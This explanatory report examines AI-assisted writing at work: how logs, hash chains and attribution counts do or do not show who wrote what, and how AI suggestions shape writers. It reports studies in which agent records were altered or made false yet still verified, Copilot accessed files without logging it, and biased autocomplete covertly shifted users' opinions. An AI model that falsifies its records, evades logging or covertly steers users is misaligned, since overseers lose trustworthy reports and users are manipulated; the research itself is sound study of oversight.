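*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores. It uses F1, which is 100 per cent for a perfect classifier and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The best classifiers scored about 97 per cent on people whose typing was not in the training data. But two of the four datasets behind that result contained no AI text. In one, participants retyped parts of a Steve Jobs speech, and in the other, they retyped their own earlier writing. On a dataset in which 90 people paraphrased AI answers as they typed,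 scores were between 76 and 87 per cent. When the researchers trained a classifier on some datasets and tested it on others, scores ranged from below 60 to 88 per cent. An employer's staff would probably differ from the training data in similar ways, so these cross-dataset scores are a better guide than the 97 per cent.

Mehta and colleagues warn that a false alarm can lead to a false accusation. According to Condrey, the method may misjudge people who type slowly, write in a second language, have a motor impairment or use a screen reader. A correct result can also mislead, because an author who types up their own handwritten draft is copying. People can also fake typing records. An auditor who finds that Ines's background chapter looks copied therefore has a reason to ask her about it, but not much more.

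### When logging software misses events

A log can also miss events that it is meant to record. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security company Pistachio, noticed by chance while testing a product that depended on Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log that Copilot sometimes gave a user information from a file without the log showing that it had opened the file. Microsoft fixed the problem in August and classified it as "important", but told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had drawn attention to the problem at a security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

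Customers who relied on the log in that period could not tell from the log itself which entries were missing. If the auditor had used it to check whether the assistant opened the study on maintenance costs, she might have wrongly concluded that it hadn't. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs found another logging failure in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, which did not log some administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged.

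Vendors sometimes disclose gaps in their logs. In March 2026, Anthropic warned on a help page that audit logs and data exports did not capture activity in Cowork, one of its agent products, and advised organisations that need audit trails for compliance not to enable it for regulated work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced a test version of a service that gives compliance teams transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code. The service does not cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run on some other companies' cloud platforms. An auditor therefore has to find out what a product logged when somebody used it, which may differ from what it logs now.

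Verifying a hash chain doesn't necessarily reveal such losses. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether AI agents may carry out an action and adds each decision to a hash chain. Under one database setting, the service treated entries as saved slightly before they were safely on disk. Over five runs, crashes destroyed the entries for seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Every chain still verified, because the lost entries were the newest and the links between the remaining ones were intact. Similarly, if somebody removed Ruth's approval from the end of the bus report's log, the other two entries would still verify. The auditor would notice only if an outsider held c62 or if another record mentioned the approval.

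Shaw's main design avoids this loss by sending each decision only after its log entry is safely stored. In 70 runs with deliberately caused faults and 155,946 requests, Shaw found no decision that reached a client but was missing from the log. The log also contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, so an entry doesn't prove that the agent carried out the action.

### Comparing the log with a second record

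*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the records that AI agents leave behind. The harness, the program that runs an agent, normally writes these records, and in all 16 agent frameworks studied it was the only writer. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers had not modified, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs with one AI model, though the records looked complete and orderly. When the model requested several actions at once, or an action in a form the harness didn't accept, the harness rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection.

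Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had altered them. The best-performing model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. By majority vote, human readers flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals. The researchers also kept a log, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. In a later test, they compared each record with this log and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

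For the bus report, the auditor could use the AI provider's log of requests as a second record, if they can get it. It might contain a request from Ines that is missing from the consultancy's log, but it would not contain a conversation in a meeting.

Zhao proves a general limit on what an auditor can conclude without an independent record. To apply this to the bus report, suppose the consultancy claims that it has labelled every AI-written passage, but could have added an unlabelled one without changing any record that somebody else keeps. The auditor would have the same evidence whether the claim was true or false, so she could not conclude that it was true, even if the consultancy's log passed every check. She could refute the claim with a single unlabelled passage that she knew an AI had written.

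Dai and colleagues also gave a coding agent called aider a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain correctly verified all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them. The designers of such systems know about this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. If Ruth had ticked a box marked "sources checked" without opening the study, a hash chain, a signature and an outside timestamp could together establish that her account ticked the box by Wednesday and that nobody has altered the entry since. These methods cannot show that what the program recorded was true or complete.

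## Working out who contributed what

The council may also want to know how much of the bus report the AI wrote. Even a complete, unaltered log doesn't give the auditor a single answer, because the answer depends on what she counts. In a simple case, three reasonable ways of counting put a person's share of the same paragraph at 10, 18 and 30 per cent.

### Counting words

Suppose the assistant writes a paragraph of 100 words, and Karl replaces 30 of them with 30 of his own. He then asks the assistant to polish the result, and it rewords 40 words, half of them Karl's. The paragraph's 100 words now consist of 50 from the assistant's first version, 10 of Karl's, and 40 from the polishing.

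| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human share by last writer | 10 of the 100 final words | 10% |
| Human share by lineage | 10 + 20 of the 100 final words | 30% |
| Human share of all words ever produced | 30 of 170 words (100 + 30 + 40) | about 18% |
| AI suggestions accepted | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Survival of the AI's first version | 50 of 100 words | 50% |

The share by last writer credits each word to whoever put it into its final form, much as "git blame" does for lines of code. It is easy to compute, but it favours whoever edits last. If the editor logged the polishing as one replacement of the whole paragraph, the assistant would be the last writer of all 100 words, and Karl's share would drop to zero even though 10 of his words remain.

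Karl's share by lineage includes every word that he wrote or that came from earlier wording of his. Some words therefore count for both him and the assistant. If Karl's 30 words were new rather than rewordings of the assistant's, the assistant's share is 90 per cent, and the two shares add up to 120 per cent. The result depends on how the log links old wording to new. If Reactant's AI agent declared no link between the 20 of Karl's words that were replaced and their replacements, his share would fall from 30 to 10 per cent.

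The share of all words produced counts work of Karl's that didn't last. But an AI can easily produce extra text, which lowers his share. If Karl had asked for five versions of the paragraph at the start and picked one, the total would have been 570 words and his share about 5 per cent, even though he would have done slightly more work.

The last two measures describe what became of the AI's text. The acceptance rate doesn't account for the size of the suggestions or for later edits. A writer who accepts one page-long suggestion out of ten may end up with more AI text than a writer who accepts nine short phrases out of ten. The survival rate reflects later edits, but not who made them. Half of the assistant's first version is gone from the paragraph, but Karl replaced only 30 of those words and the assistant replaced the other 20.

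All five measures give every word or suggestion equal weight. Correcting "40" to "14" in the bus report would have changed one word in a 600-word summary, less than 0.2 per cent of it. Yet that correction might have mattered more to the council than everything else Karl wrote. If he had deleted the sentence instead, that edit would have left none of his words in the final text. A large human share also doesn't prove that anyone checked the AI's part.

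### Counting decisions

People who build AI products have run into the same problem. For *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (He and Do, 2025), two IBM researchers interviewed 12 people who work on such products at a large multinational company. One interviewee described a case in which a person makes all the connections between ideas but an AI writes all the text, and found it "hard to give that a number". Another wondered whether a chart was entirely AI-generated if a person had asked for it and then requested two changes.

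In *Who wrote this?* (2026), Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, tried to quantify each party's contribution to an article written with Claude. The article was about their analysis of more than 8,000 public comment letters to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zach gave Claude the topic, the angles to explore and rules about style, and Claude wrote the first draft from the project's records. They saved a numbered snapshot each time the text passed between them, 26 in all after the first draft. They also kept the full conversation and a log of the handovers.

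Zach first counted the surviving words by who had typed them. Claude's first draft accounted for 24 per cent, Claude's later passes for 48 per cent, Zach's own edits for 26 per cent, and an outside editor for 2 per cent. Zach considered this count misleading. For example, one passage compares two scholars who had sent in opposing letters. Claude found the letters and wrote every word of the passage, but only because Zach had named both scholars and asked for the comparison.

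The second count therefore covered changes instead of words. Zach and Claude identified 83 substantive changes across the versions and coded each by who had caused it. People had caused 87 per cent of them, and Zach alone 84 per cent. Claude had caused the other 11 changes, all of which involved checking facts, retrieving material or routine upkeep.

The word count misses one of Zach's corrections. The draft used three letter writers as examples and identified them as chief executives or chief financial officers. On a fifth reading, Zach left a note: "THESE LETTERS DO NOT SAY CEO." Claude confirmed that the titles came from the submission form and were not in the letters. It then rewrote the example, checked the other people quoted in the article and replaced two more. Zach's note kept an error out of the published article, but none of its six words would count as his in the final text.

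The 87 per cent figure is less reliable than the word count. Zach produced it with help from the AI, so both were assessing their own contributions, and nobody else coded the changes to check the result. The percentage gives a corrected title the same weight as a new argument. It also covers only changes made after the first draft, so it leaves out anything Claude decided in that draft that nobody later changed. About 41 per cent of the first draft survived, which Zach treats as a sign of how closely the human read and judged it. But Claude also revised the text, so it may have removed some of the lost words itself, as in Karl's paragraph.

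Still, Zach could not have made either count without the snapshots and the conversation. Zach also ran the finished article through two AI detectors. Pangram estimated its AI content at 18 per cent, far below the 72 per cent that Claude had typed, and GPTZero classified it as a likely mix of AI and human writing. One article can't show how accurate the detectors are in general.

### Whether the text feels like the writer's own

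The auditor could also ask the writers how much of the report they regard as their own. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) compared writers' sense of ownership with a log. They asked 176 people to write three texts of at least 200 words in an online editor: an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. The AI offered at most one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. Suggestions appeared in grey and turned black when the writer accepted them.

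The editor logged each request, whether the writer accepted or ignored the suggestion, the time, and the writer's edits. From this log, the researchers estimated that accepted suggestions supplied about 31 per cent of the final words in the proposals and 28 per cent in the cover letters. After each task, participants answered four questions about ownership, responsibility, and their personal and emotional connection to the text. On the resulting seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposals than for the emails, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letters. Participants found the tasks with AI less demanding and made fewer edits in them.

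The study paired each kind of assistance with one kind of text, so some of the drop may be due to the difference between an email and a cover letter. The study's other comparison doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers randomly chose half of the participants to submit a sample of their earlier writing, whose style the AI imitated. These participants used about five percentage points more AI text than the others, yet their ownership scores were 0.43 points higher.

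An auditor therefore can't infer how attached writers feel to a text from how much of it the AI wrote, or the reverse. If the assistant had learned to write like Ines, she might sincerely regard the summary as hers. That would matter to an employer who wants her to feel responsible for it, but it wouldn't be evidence of where the sentence about maintenance costs came from.

### What writers remember

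*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) found that writers misremember what came from an AI, based on an experiment with 184 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered the experiment's design in advance.

Each participant thought of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They worked on half of the problems alone and half with a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, using the chatbot for half of them. This produced all four combinations of human and AI-assisted ideas and sentences. About a week later, the researchers showed participants their own sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, participants said whether AI had helped them come up with the idea and whether it had helped them write the sentence.

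| How the participant had worked | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and sentence alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Idea with AI, sentence alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Idea alone, sentence with AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Idea and sentence with AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The researchers estimated these percentages with a statistical model. When participants had put an AI's idea into their own words, they were right about its source less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing, because they usually took the idea for their own. Yet their average confidence in those answers was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 85 when they had worked alone. In these mixed cases, confident answers about ideas were no more likely to be right. Participants also overestimated their overall accuracy, by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences.

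The researchers estimate that participants guessed "on my own" 57 per cent of the time when they had forgotten an idea's source, but "with AI" 60 per cent of the time when they had forgotten a sentence's source. More than half said they had sometimes used style, such as tone or grammar, to decide. Memory errors can therefore give writers too little credit as well as too much.

The tasks were short, participants did them in one sitting, and few expected a memory test. The consultants had worked on the bus report for three days and might remember more of it, although they might also have to answer questions months later. A good log is clearly better evidence of where a passage came from than their memory is. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that teachers and reviewers ask for the log along with the finished work, and that writers note where the ideas came from.

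But the edit history alone wouldn't help in the case where participants did worst. If Ines had taken an idea from the assistant and typed the sentence herself, the edit history would show only her typing, so the auditor would also need the stored conversation.

### AI influence that leaves no AI text

A person can type text whose ideas, structure or opinions came from an AI. Ines might have asked a chatbot for an outline, followed it heading by heading, and written every sentence herself. The text would then be entirely hers by all the word counts.

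*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens with suggestions that appear at the cursor while someone is writing. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece about social media, and showed them a replay of the session. The AI, based on GPT-3, offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused for a couple of seconds, and the researchers had instructed it to argue either for or against social media. Participants described reading a suggestion and deciding whether they agreed with it, often before they had finished their own thought. One said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the AI. Others wrote counter-arguments to suggestions they had rejected, so the AI influenced their choice of subject even though they disagreed with it. Most felt fully in control because they could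 change the text at any time.

The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, including 462 in which people wrote without AI. Those who wrote with AI took an average of about 31 per cent of their text from its suggestions. The odds that a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, appeared in an essay were 3.97 times higher when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. They were still 1.65 times higher when the researchers counted only text that people had written themselves.

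These odds don't prove that the suggestions caused the difference. The AI based its suggestions partly on what the writer had typed, so someone already heading towards a topic would probably have seen more suggestions about it. Comparing the groups gives stronger evidence. Compared with people who had no AI, those whose AI criticised social media wrote more about its harms, and those whose AI praised it wrote more about its benefits.

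AI suggestions can also change what people think. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments on this by Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University and elsewhere. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some with suggestions that the researchers had deliberately biased in favour of testing. Afterwards, the views of those who received the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the views of people who had written without AI. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

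In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. The views of participants who received AI suggestions again shifted towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not. Warning participants about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

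About 30 per cent of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and their views shifted too. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the main comparison because these people chose to refuse the suggestions and may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers also biased the AI on purpose and measured only short-term effects. But the finding matters for anyone relying on a log, because the AI's share of those essays would be zero by any word count. If the editor had also logged ignored suggestions, an auditor could see what each writer had been shown, but not whether it had changed that writer's mind.

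Even when a person starts with a clear opinion, an AI may alter how it comes across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each proposal. An AI then wrote a version from the rating, the list or the paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI's text only 23 per cent of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

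More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones an AI had worked on. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The distortion shrank but remained when the AI worked from the writer's full paragraph. Most writers had said they didn't want an AI to make their political views seem more extreme. A count of decisions like Zach's would attribute these opinions to the writers, who supplied them, but wouldn't measure the change in strength.

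Researchers have begun looking for ways to measure this kind of influence. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compares what people write with the suggestions they saw, whether or not they copied anything. Texts written with AI help were closer to the suggestions in wording, structure and sentiment than texts written without it, but the increase in similarity of meaning was not consistently significant. An auditor could make the same comparison if the log included the suggestions. A close resemblance would not prove influence, though, because two people who summarise the same study will also produce similar texts.

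*IdeaLens* (2026) presents a classifier that tries to tell from the finished text whether a person or an AI came up with the ideas, regardless of who wrote the words. It labelled 94.7 per cent of AI-written documents based on human ideas as human, while Pangram did so for only 43.8 per cent. If Ines had typed up a chatbot's ideas, the auditor would have the opposite task of finding AI ideas in human prose. For that case, the researchers collected 50 stories that people had written from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the stories. A classifier that worked well on such texts might help the auditor where the log contains only typing. The auditor would still have to ask Ines which ideas came from the chatbot, and Ines might not remember.

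## What colleagues and the public gain from the record, and what it costs the writers

Ines may not remember where an idea in the bus report came from, but colleagues who can read the log can look it up. Suppose Karl doubts the 40 per cent figure. He finds the sentence in the log and sees that the assistant wrote it. Ines never worked the figure out herself, so he knows to check it against the cited study. If the study gives 14 per cent, he has a reason to check every other figure in the same response. Without the log, he would probably correct only that number.

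In *Who Asked for This?*, the researcher who traced a puzzling passage to a vague instruction could also tell from the history which passages the AI had generated and which it had only proofread. A colleague would check the two kinds differently, because a proofread passage still contains its author's claims, while a generated one may contain claims that nobody has examined.

Recipients of AI-written work have the most to gain from the record. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) points out that effort the writer saves can become extra work for the recipient. It cites a survey of US desk workers in which 38 per cent had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. Those recipients estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. A log would show them which parts to check first and whom to ask about them, though it wouldn't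 improve the work itself. It would also show who had approved the text, if anyone had.

### How much co-writers want to see

Joshi and Yeh (2026), in *Show Me Your Prompts!*, tested how much of each other's prompting co-writers want to see. They recruited eight pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair wrote persuasive essays in a shared editor with an AI assistant. The partners first brainstormed together for five minutes. One then wrote a paragraph for about four minutes while the other watched, and then they swapped roles. Each pair did this four times, with a different level of sharing each time.

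| Level of sharing | What the partner saw | Overall rank | Partner's median rating for following the writer's thinking (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details | The prompt and the original text, once the writer had accepted the AI's version | 1 | 6 |
| Everything | The whole process live, including the typing of the prompt | 2 | 7 |
| Placeholder | A note reading "Generated by AI" | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | Only the new text | 4 | 2 |

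Every participant ranked "details" first or second and "nothing" third or fourth. Five said they wanted to check the AI's text for mistakes. One thought the placeholder increased distrust, because it showed that an AI had written the passage but gave the reader nothing to judge it by. A general note that a report is "AI-assisted" has the same weakness.

The writers' comfort ratings did not differ meaningfully between the four levels. In their written answers, however, half described some discomfort about sharing, especially when their partner could watch live. Six worried about what their partner would think of their prompts, although only one admitted to judging the partner's. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in comfort. Nearly all of them were used to writing with others and comfortable doing so. Five said they might feel less at ease sharing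 prompts with, for example, a supervisor. Karl might not mind Ines reading his prompts, but he might mind Ruth reading them because she heads the team.

Lehmann and colleagues studied sharing over a longer period, a week. They gave 30 people in 14 teams a shared editor where AI agents reply in comments. Each team worked on a document of its own or on an essay about AI in daily life. In the 13 teams with complete logs, people accepted 136 AI replies to a co-writer's comment. In 48 cases, someone other than the person who had asked for the reply accepted it.

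A visible reply can therefore get a second reader before it enters the text. The figures don't show how carefully that person read it, and each of the two people may have assumed the other had checked it. One team remarked that agents cannot take responsibility for mistakes. If Ines requests a summary and Karl accepts it, a log with both names at least helps them decide who should have checked the figures in it.

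The teams also had more to read than they wanted. Agents left 376 comments while carrying out tasks across whole documents, and people accepted very few of the suggestions in them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the shared comments led to better texts, and most participants came from universities.

### What readers outside the team can learn

The public usually sees only the finished text. The organisations that KPMG's withdrawn report misdescribed could say the claims were wrong, but they couldn't see how the claims got into the text.

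Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues (2026), in *DraftMarks*, displayed a text's writing history within the text. In their reading tool, a strip of masking tape marks a passage the AI generated, and a smudge marks one whose tone it changed. Readers can click on eraser crumbs to see the writer's prompt, and traces of glue show where the writer removed AI text. The researchers recruited 70 people who write for work, such as teachers, journalists and copywriters, and gave them a 600-word essay written with ChatGPT. Half read it in DraftMarks, while the others saw the AI's sentences highlighted, with the chat log beside the essay.

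DraftMarks readers correctly answered an average of 4.29 of seven questions about the essay and how it was written, while the other readers averaged 2.86. The gap was widest on a question about where changes had occurred, which 18 of the 35 DraftMarks readers answered correctly, compared with one of the other 35.

The second group's results suggest that publishing a chat log can make readers overconfident. These readers could read the conversation and got about 41 per cent of the answers right, yet they rated their confidence in their assessment at 5.27 out of 7, not far below the DraftMarks readers' 5.81. A council that received the bus report with a chat log attached might likewise feel better informed than it was. A reader could also answer all seven questions correctly without knowing whether any claim in the essay was true.

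Not every reader wants this much information. In earlier interviews with 21 people, Siddiqui and colleagues found that teachers wanted detailed traces because these showed where a student was struggling. Academic reviewers mostly regarded the traces as extra work, though some wanted to know whether an AI had supplied the ideas. General readers used them to judge how much effort the author had made, and seeing how the text was put together could sharply reduce their trust.

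### Writing under observation

A visible record also changes how people write. In *The Hallmark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2024) asked 13 published creative writers to spend 20 minutes on each of two short stories, with GPT-4 available for both. They wrote one with an ordinary chat window beside the text and the other with HaLLMark, which highlighted the AI's wording and showed its share of the text in a pie chart. On average, the AI's wording made up 13.66 per cent of the text with the chat window and 3.48 per cent with HaLLMark, although the writers sent about as many prompts each way.

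HaLLMark stopped counting a phrase as AI-written once the writer reworded it, and one participant said the display had encouraged such rewording. Part of the drop in AI-written text may therefore be AI ideas in new words. An employer who shows staff their AI percentage might get the same result. Staff could improve their score by rephrasing a sentence about maintenance costs while keeping its 40 per cent figure.

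Most of the writers thought HaLLMark would help them explain their AI use to publishers. But one feared that readers would "nit-pick" a fully transparent text, and another didn't want to share the percentages in case readers reduced the work to a single number. The second fear seems reasonable, because the percentages depend so much on the method of counting. HaLLMark also let writers edit their own interaction history, because its designers wanted to help them follow publishers' rules rather than enforce them. That protects the writers, but it makes the history much weaker evidence for an auditor.

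In *Plotania* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 mostly amateur writers composed a story in four 12-minute sessions. In some sessions, the editor displayed the AI's share of the work. With this display alone, participants found it easier to tell their own contribution from the AI's (5.95 on a seven-point scale, against 5.00 without it) and used the AI slightly less. In interviews, some described anxiety. One had written several hundred words of outline and was annoyed that the program still credited the AI with more. Another worried that publishing platforms would draw the same conclusion. The program calculated the shares using a language model and weights chosen by its designers, so these writers may have been right to object. Hu and colleagues describe their numerical results as exploratory because the study was too small to detect modest effects.

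Some material in a log is embarrassing or confidential. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that automatic traces can expose hesitation, light revision or heavy reliance on AI, none of which the writer chose to publish. One of Joshi and Yeh's participants was afraid of looking stupid. If Ines expects Ruth to read her prompts, she may stop asking the assistant to explain terms she thinks she should know, and so understand the subject less well. She might also have pasted a manufacturer's confidential price offer into a prompt. If the consultancy handed over the full log, the council would see the price even if it wasn't in the report.

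A log kept to trace errors can also be used to monitor staff. It shows when Karl started work, how long he paused and how often he asked the AI for help, and a manager could use this to rank him against Ines. Hoque and colleagues warn that publishers might use a tool like theirs to police writers, and mention similar criticism of Turnitin, a program for checking student work. Their experiment didn't test this prediction. Employees would probably feel more uncomfortable than the participants in these studies, who were volunteers whose jobs didn't depend on the record.

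### Why people hide their AI use

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites findings that disclosing AI use can reduce trust in a person and make them seem less competent. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) cites evidence that trust falls further among readers who already dislike AI, and warns that audit-style tools may invite undue scrutiny. If Ines discloses her prompts and Karl doesn't, colleagues may think less of her even though both used the AI assistant in the same way.

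Many people therefore say nothing unless someone asks. Among the freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 39 per cent disclosed AI use only when a client asked, and another 7 per cent said they would not disclose it at all. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would tell colleagues but not clients. One was proud of the work but still felt a need to be careful, because "there is a stigma".

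Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 knowledge workers between December 2024 and January 2025. One had used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't correct her when she took him for a genius. Another kept quiet because the employer's AI rules were still in draft. Besides wanting to avoid stigma, some interviewees saw removing the signs of AI from a text as proof of their own expertise. So an employer who promises not to punish AI use may still not hear about all of it. Xia and colleagues point out that this secrecy also keeps people from learning from each other. The colleague with the spreadsheet, for instance, never found out that she could have asked an AI herself.

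Strict rules can lead employees to use AI where their employer can't see it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) examines AI use by blind and low-vision software professionals. Three participants avoided AI on company devices but used it on their personal laptops. Some participants felt they had to choose between hiding their use and working more slowly than their colleagues, so a ban may disadvantage disabled employees more than others.

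Logging, like a ban, could drive people to private tools. If Ines expects trouble over her prompts, she can use the chatbot on her phone instead. The consultancy would then have a detailed log of her harmless requests but no record of the ones she was worried about. The studies above concern disclosure and bans, so they don't show how often logging has this effect, but the motives they describe would apply.

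*The Fabricated Front* (2026) argues that employers should define what a person has to contribute to a piece of work, instead of asking only whether the person used AI. At the consultancy, such a rule might require somebody to open the source of every figure. That would probably have caught the 40 per cent, whereas a note that the report was AI-assisted would not. The paper's participants told an AI interviewer, Claude, about things they hid from managers and clients. They may have been franker with a listener who had no power over them, but nobody observed what they did at work.

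### Who takes the blame

A log can protect a reviewer as well as incriminate one. Suppose Ruth received the finished bus report at half past four on Wednesday, her director had told her to send it by five, and she had left a comment asking for another day. If the log records all this, the auditor can see that Ruth had only half an hour to check 4,000 words and their sources, and would question the director next.

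Most edit histories contain much less than this. The director may have set the deadline by phone. Somebody else chose the AI assistant, and a budget cut may have removed the second reviewer the year before. The document's history names none of the people behind these decisions, but it records Ruth's name and the exact time of her click, so an organisation looking for someone to blame will find her first.

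The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which public attention centred on the operators' mistakes although the systems' design had contributed.

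The idea doesn't excuse every reviewer. If Ruth had two free days and the authority to stop the report, but approved it without opening it, she deserves much of the blame. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs to know when Ruth received the final text, who set the deadline, and whether anyone overruled her objections. The consultancy would have to record these things deliberately, because editing software that tracks changes won't capture them. Ruth also needs her own access to the log. Otherwise she depends on her employer to produce the comment in which she asked for more time.

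### Who should have access, for how long and for what purpose

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that different readers should get different views of the same record, such as a detailed one for teachers and a simpler one for publication. They leave open who would control the settings. If Ines controlled them, she could hide the request behind the faulty summary, and if the director did, the comment about the deadline might disappear. The consultancy would do better to agree on the rules before anyone starts writing. For the bus report, they might look like this:

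| Who | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | To question and correct passages | Prompts and original text behind accepted AI passages |
| Reviewer | To decide whether to approve the report | The same, plus the cited sources |
| Auditor | To investigate a particular error | All entries about the affected passages, their review and its deadline |
| Managers | To confirm that required checks took place | The record of those checks, without typing times or prompt counts |
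| Council and public | To decide how far to rely on the report | A statement of how the team used AI, who reviewed the report and what that person checked |

The first row matches the level of sharing that Joshi and Yeh's participants liked best. It keeps discarded prompts and live typing private, which should remove some of the discomfort they described. The other rows are a matter of judgement. Restricting managers' access, for example, makes it harder for them to notice when someone relies too heavily on AI, but gives staff less reason to move their work elsewhere. Whoever prepares entries for the auditor should also be able to black out confidential material, such as the manufacturer's price, as long as the auditor can see that something is missing.

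How long to keep the log depends on how long people rely on the document. A city may run its new buses for more than a decade, so questions about the report could arise long after a 180-day log has expired. Keystrokes and discarded prompts are of little use once the report is finished, and they reveal the most about the writers. The consultancy could delete them a few weeks after delivery, and keep the approved version, the requests behind its AI passages and the record of its review for as long as the council uses the report. If somebody disputes the report in the meantime, deletion should stop. Otherwise, the consultancy could wait for awkward entries to expire.

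In the European Union, a log of Ines's prompts and typing is personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation limits what her employer may do with it. An organisation needs a specified purpose for collecting personal data, may not reuse it for an incompatible one, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. A consultancy that told its staff the log was for tracing errors would struggle to justify using it in Ines's pay review. Ines would find that limit easier to trust if the software also showed her a record of each time a manager opened her prompts.

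## How people check AI output

Ruth could have checked the bus report in several ways before approving it. Suppose it contains 30 figures from published studies, and only the maintenance saving is wrong.

| Method | What Ruth would do | Would she catch the 40 per cent figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Skim | Read quickly for anything odd | Only if she knows enough about bus fleets to find it surprising |
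| Sample | Compare five figures, picked at random, with their sources | One chance in six |
| Compare with sources | Open the cited study for every figure | Very probably |
| Run tests | Have software check that totals add up and links work | No, unless a test compares the figure with the study |
| Rely on the past record | Approve because the assistant's earlier summaries were right | No |
| Redo the task | Write her own summary from the studies and compare the two | Very probably, but the assistant would have saved her little time |

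People who are used to doing a task themselves may redo it even when their job is to oversee an AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with experience of grading in computer science or psychology checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most started by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups of participants later called this inefficient. One participant said the layout of the answers had brought back "old habits" from grading exams.

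On reflection, the participants thought it more realistic to check only some of the answers. Some would have picked unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, because they expected the AI to do worst there. Others would have picked students who might fail because of a mistake, or answers that were quick or fun to check. Choosing by the consequences of a mistake would make sense for Ruth too, since the council cares more about the maintenance saving than about the year another city bought its first electric bus. Choosing answers that are easy to check would leave the hardest mistakes in place. The workshops were about how people approached the task and did not measure how many grading errors they caught.

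### Shortcuts that developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers could watch their coding agents work but rarely did, and mostly checked the finished code. How closely they read the code depended on its purpose. One, who works on parts of larger systems, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

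The interviewed developers also took four shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although a test covers only what somebody thought to test. Many skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Several trusted the agent when it used a technology they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". Reading every line is therefore not always a substantive review, because the reader must also be able to judge the code.

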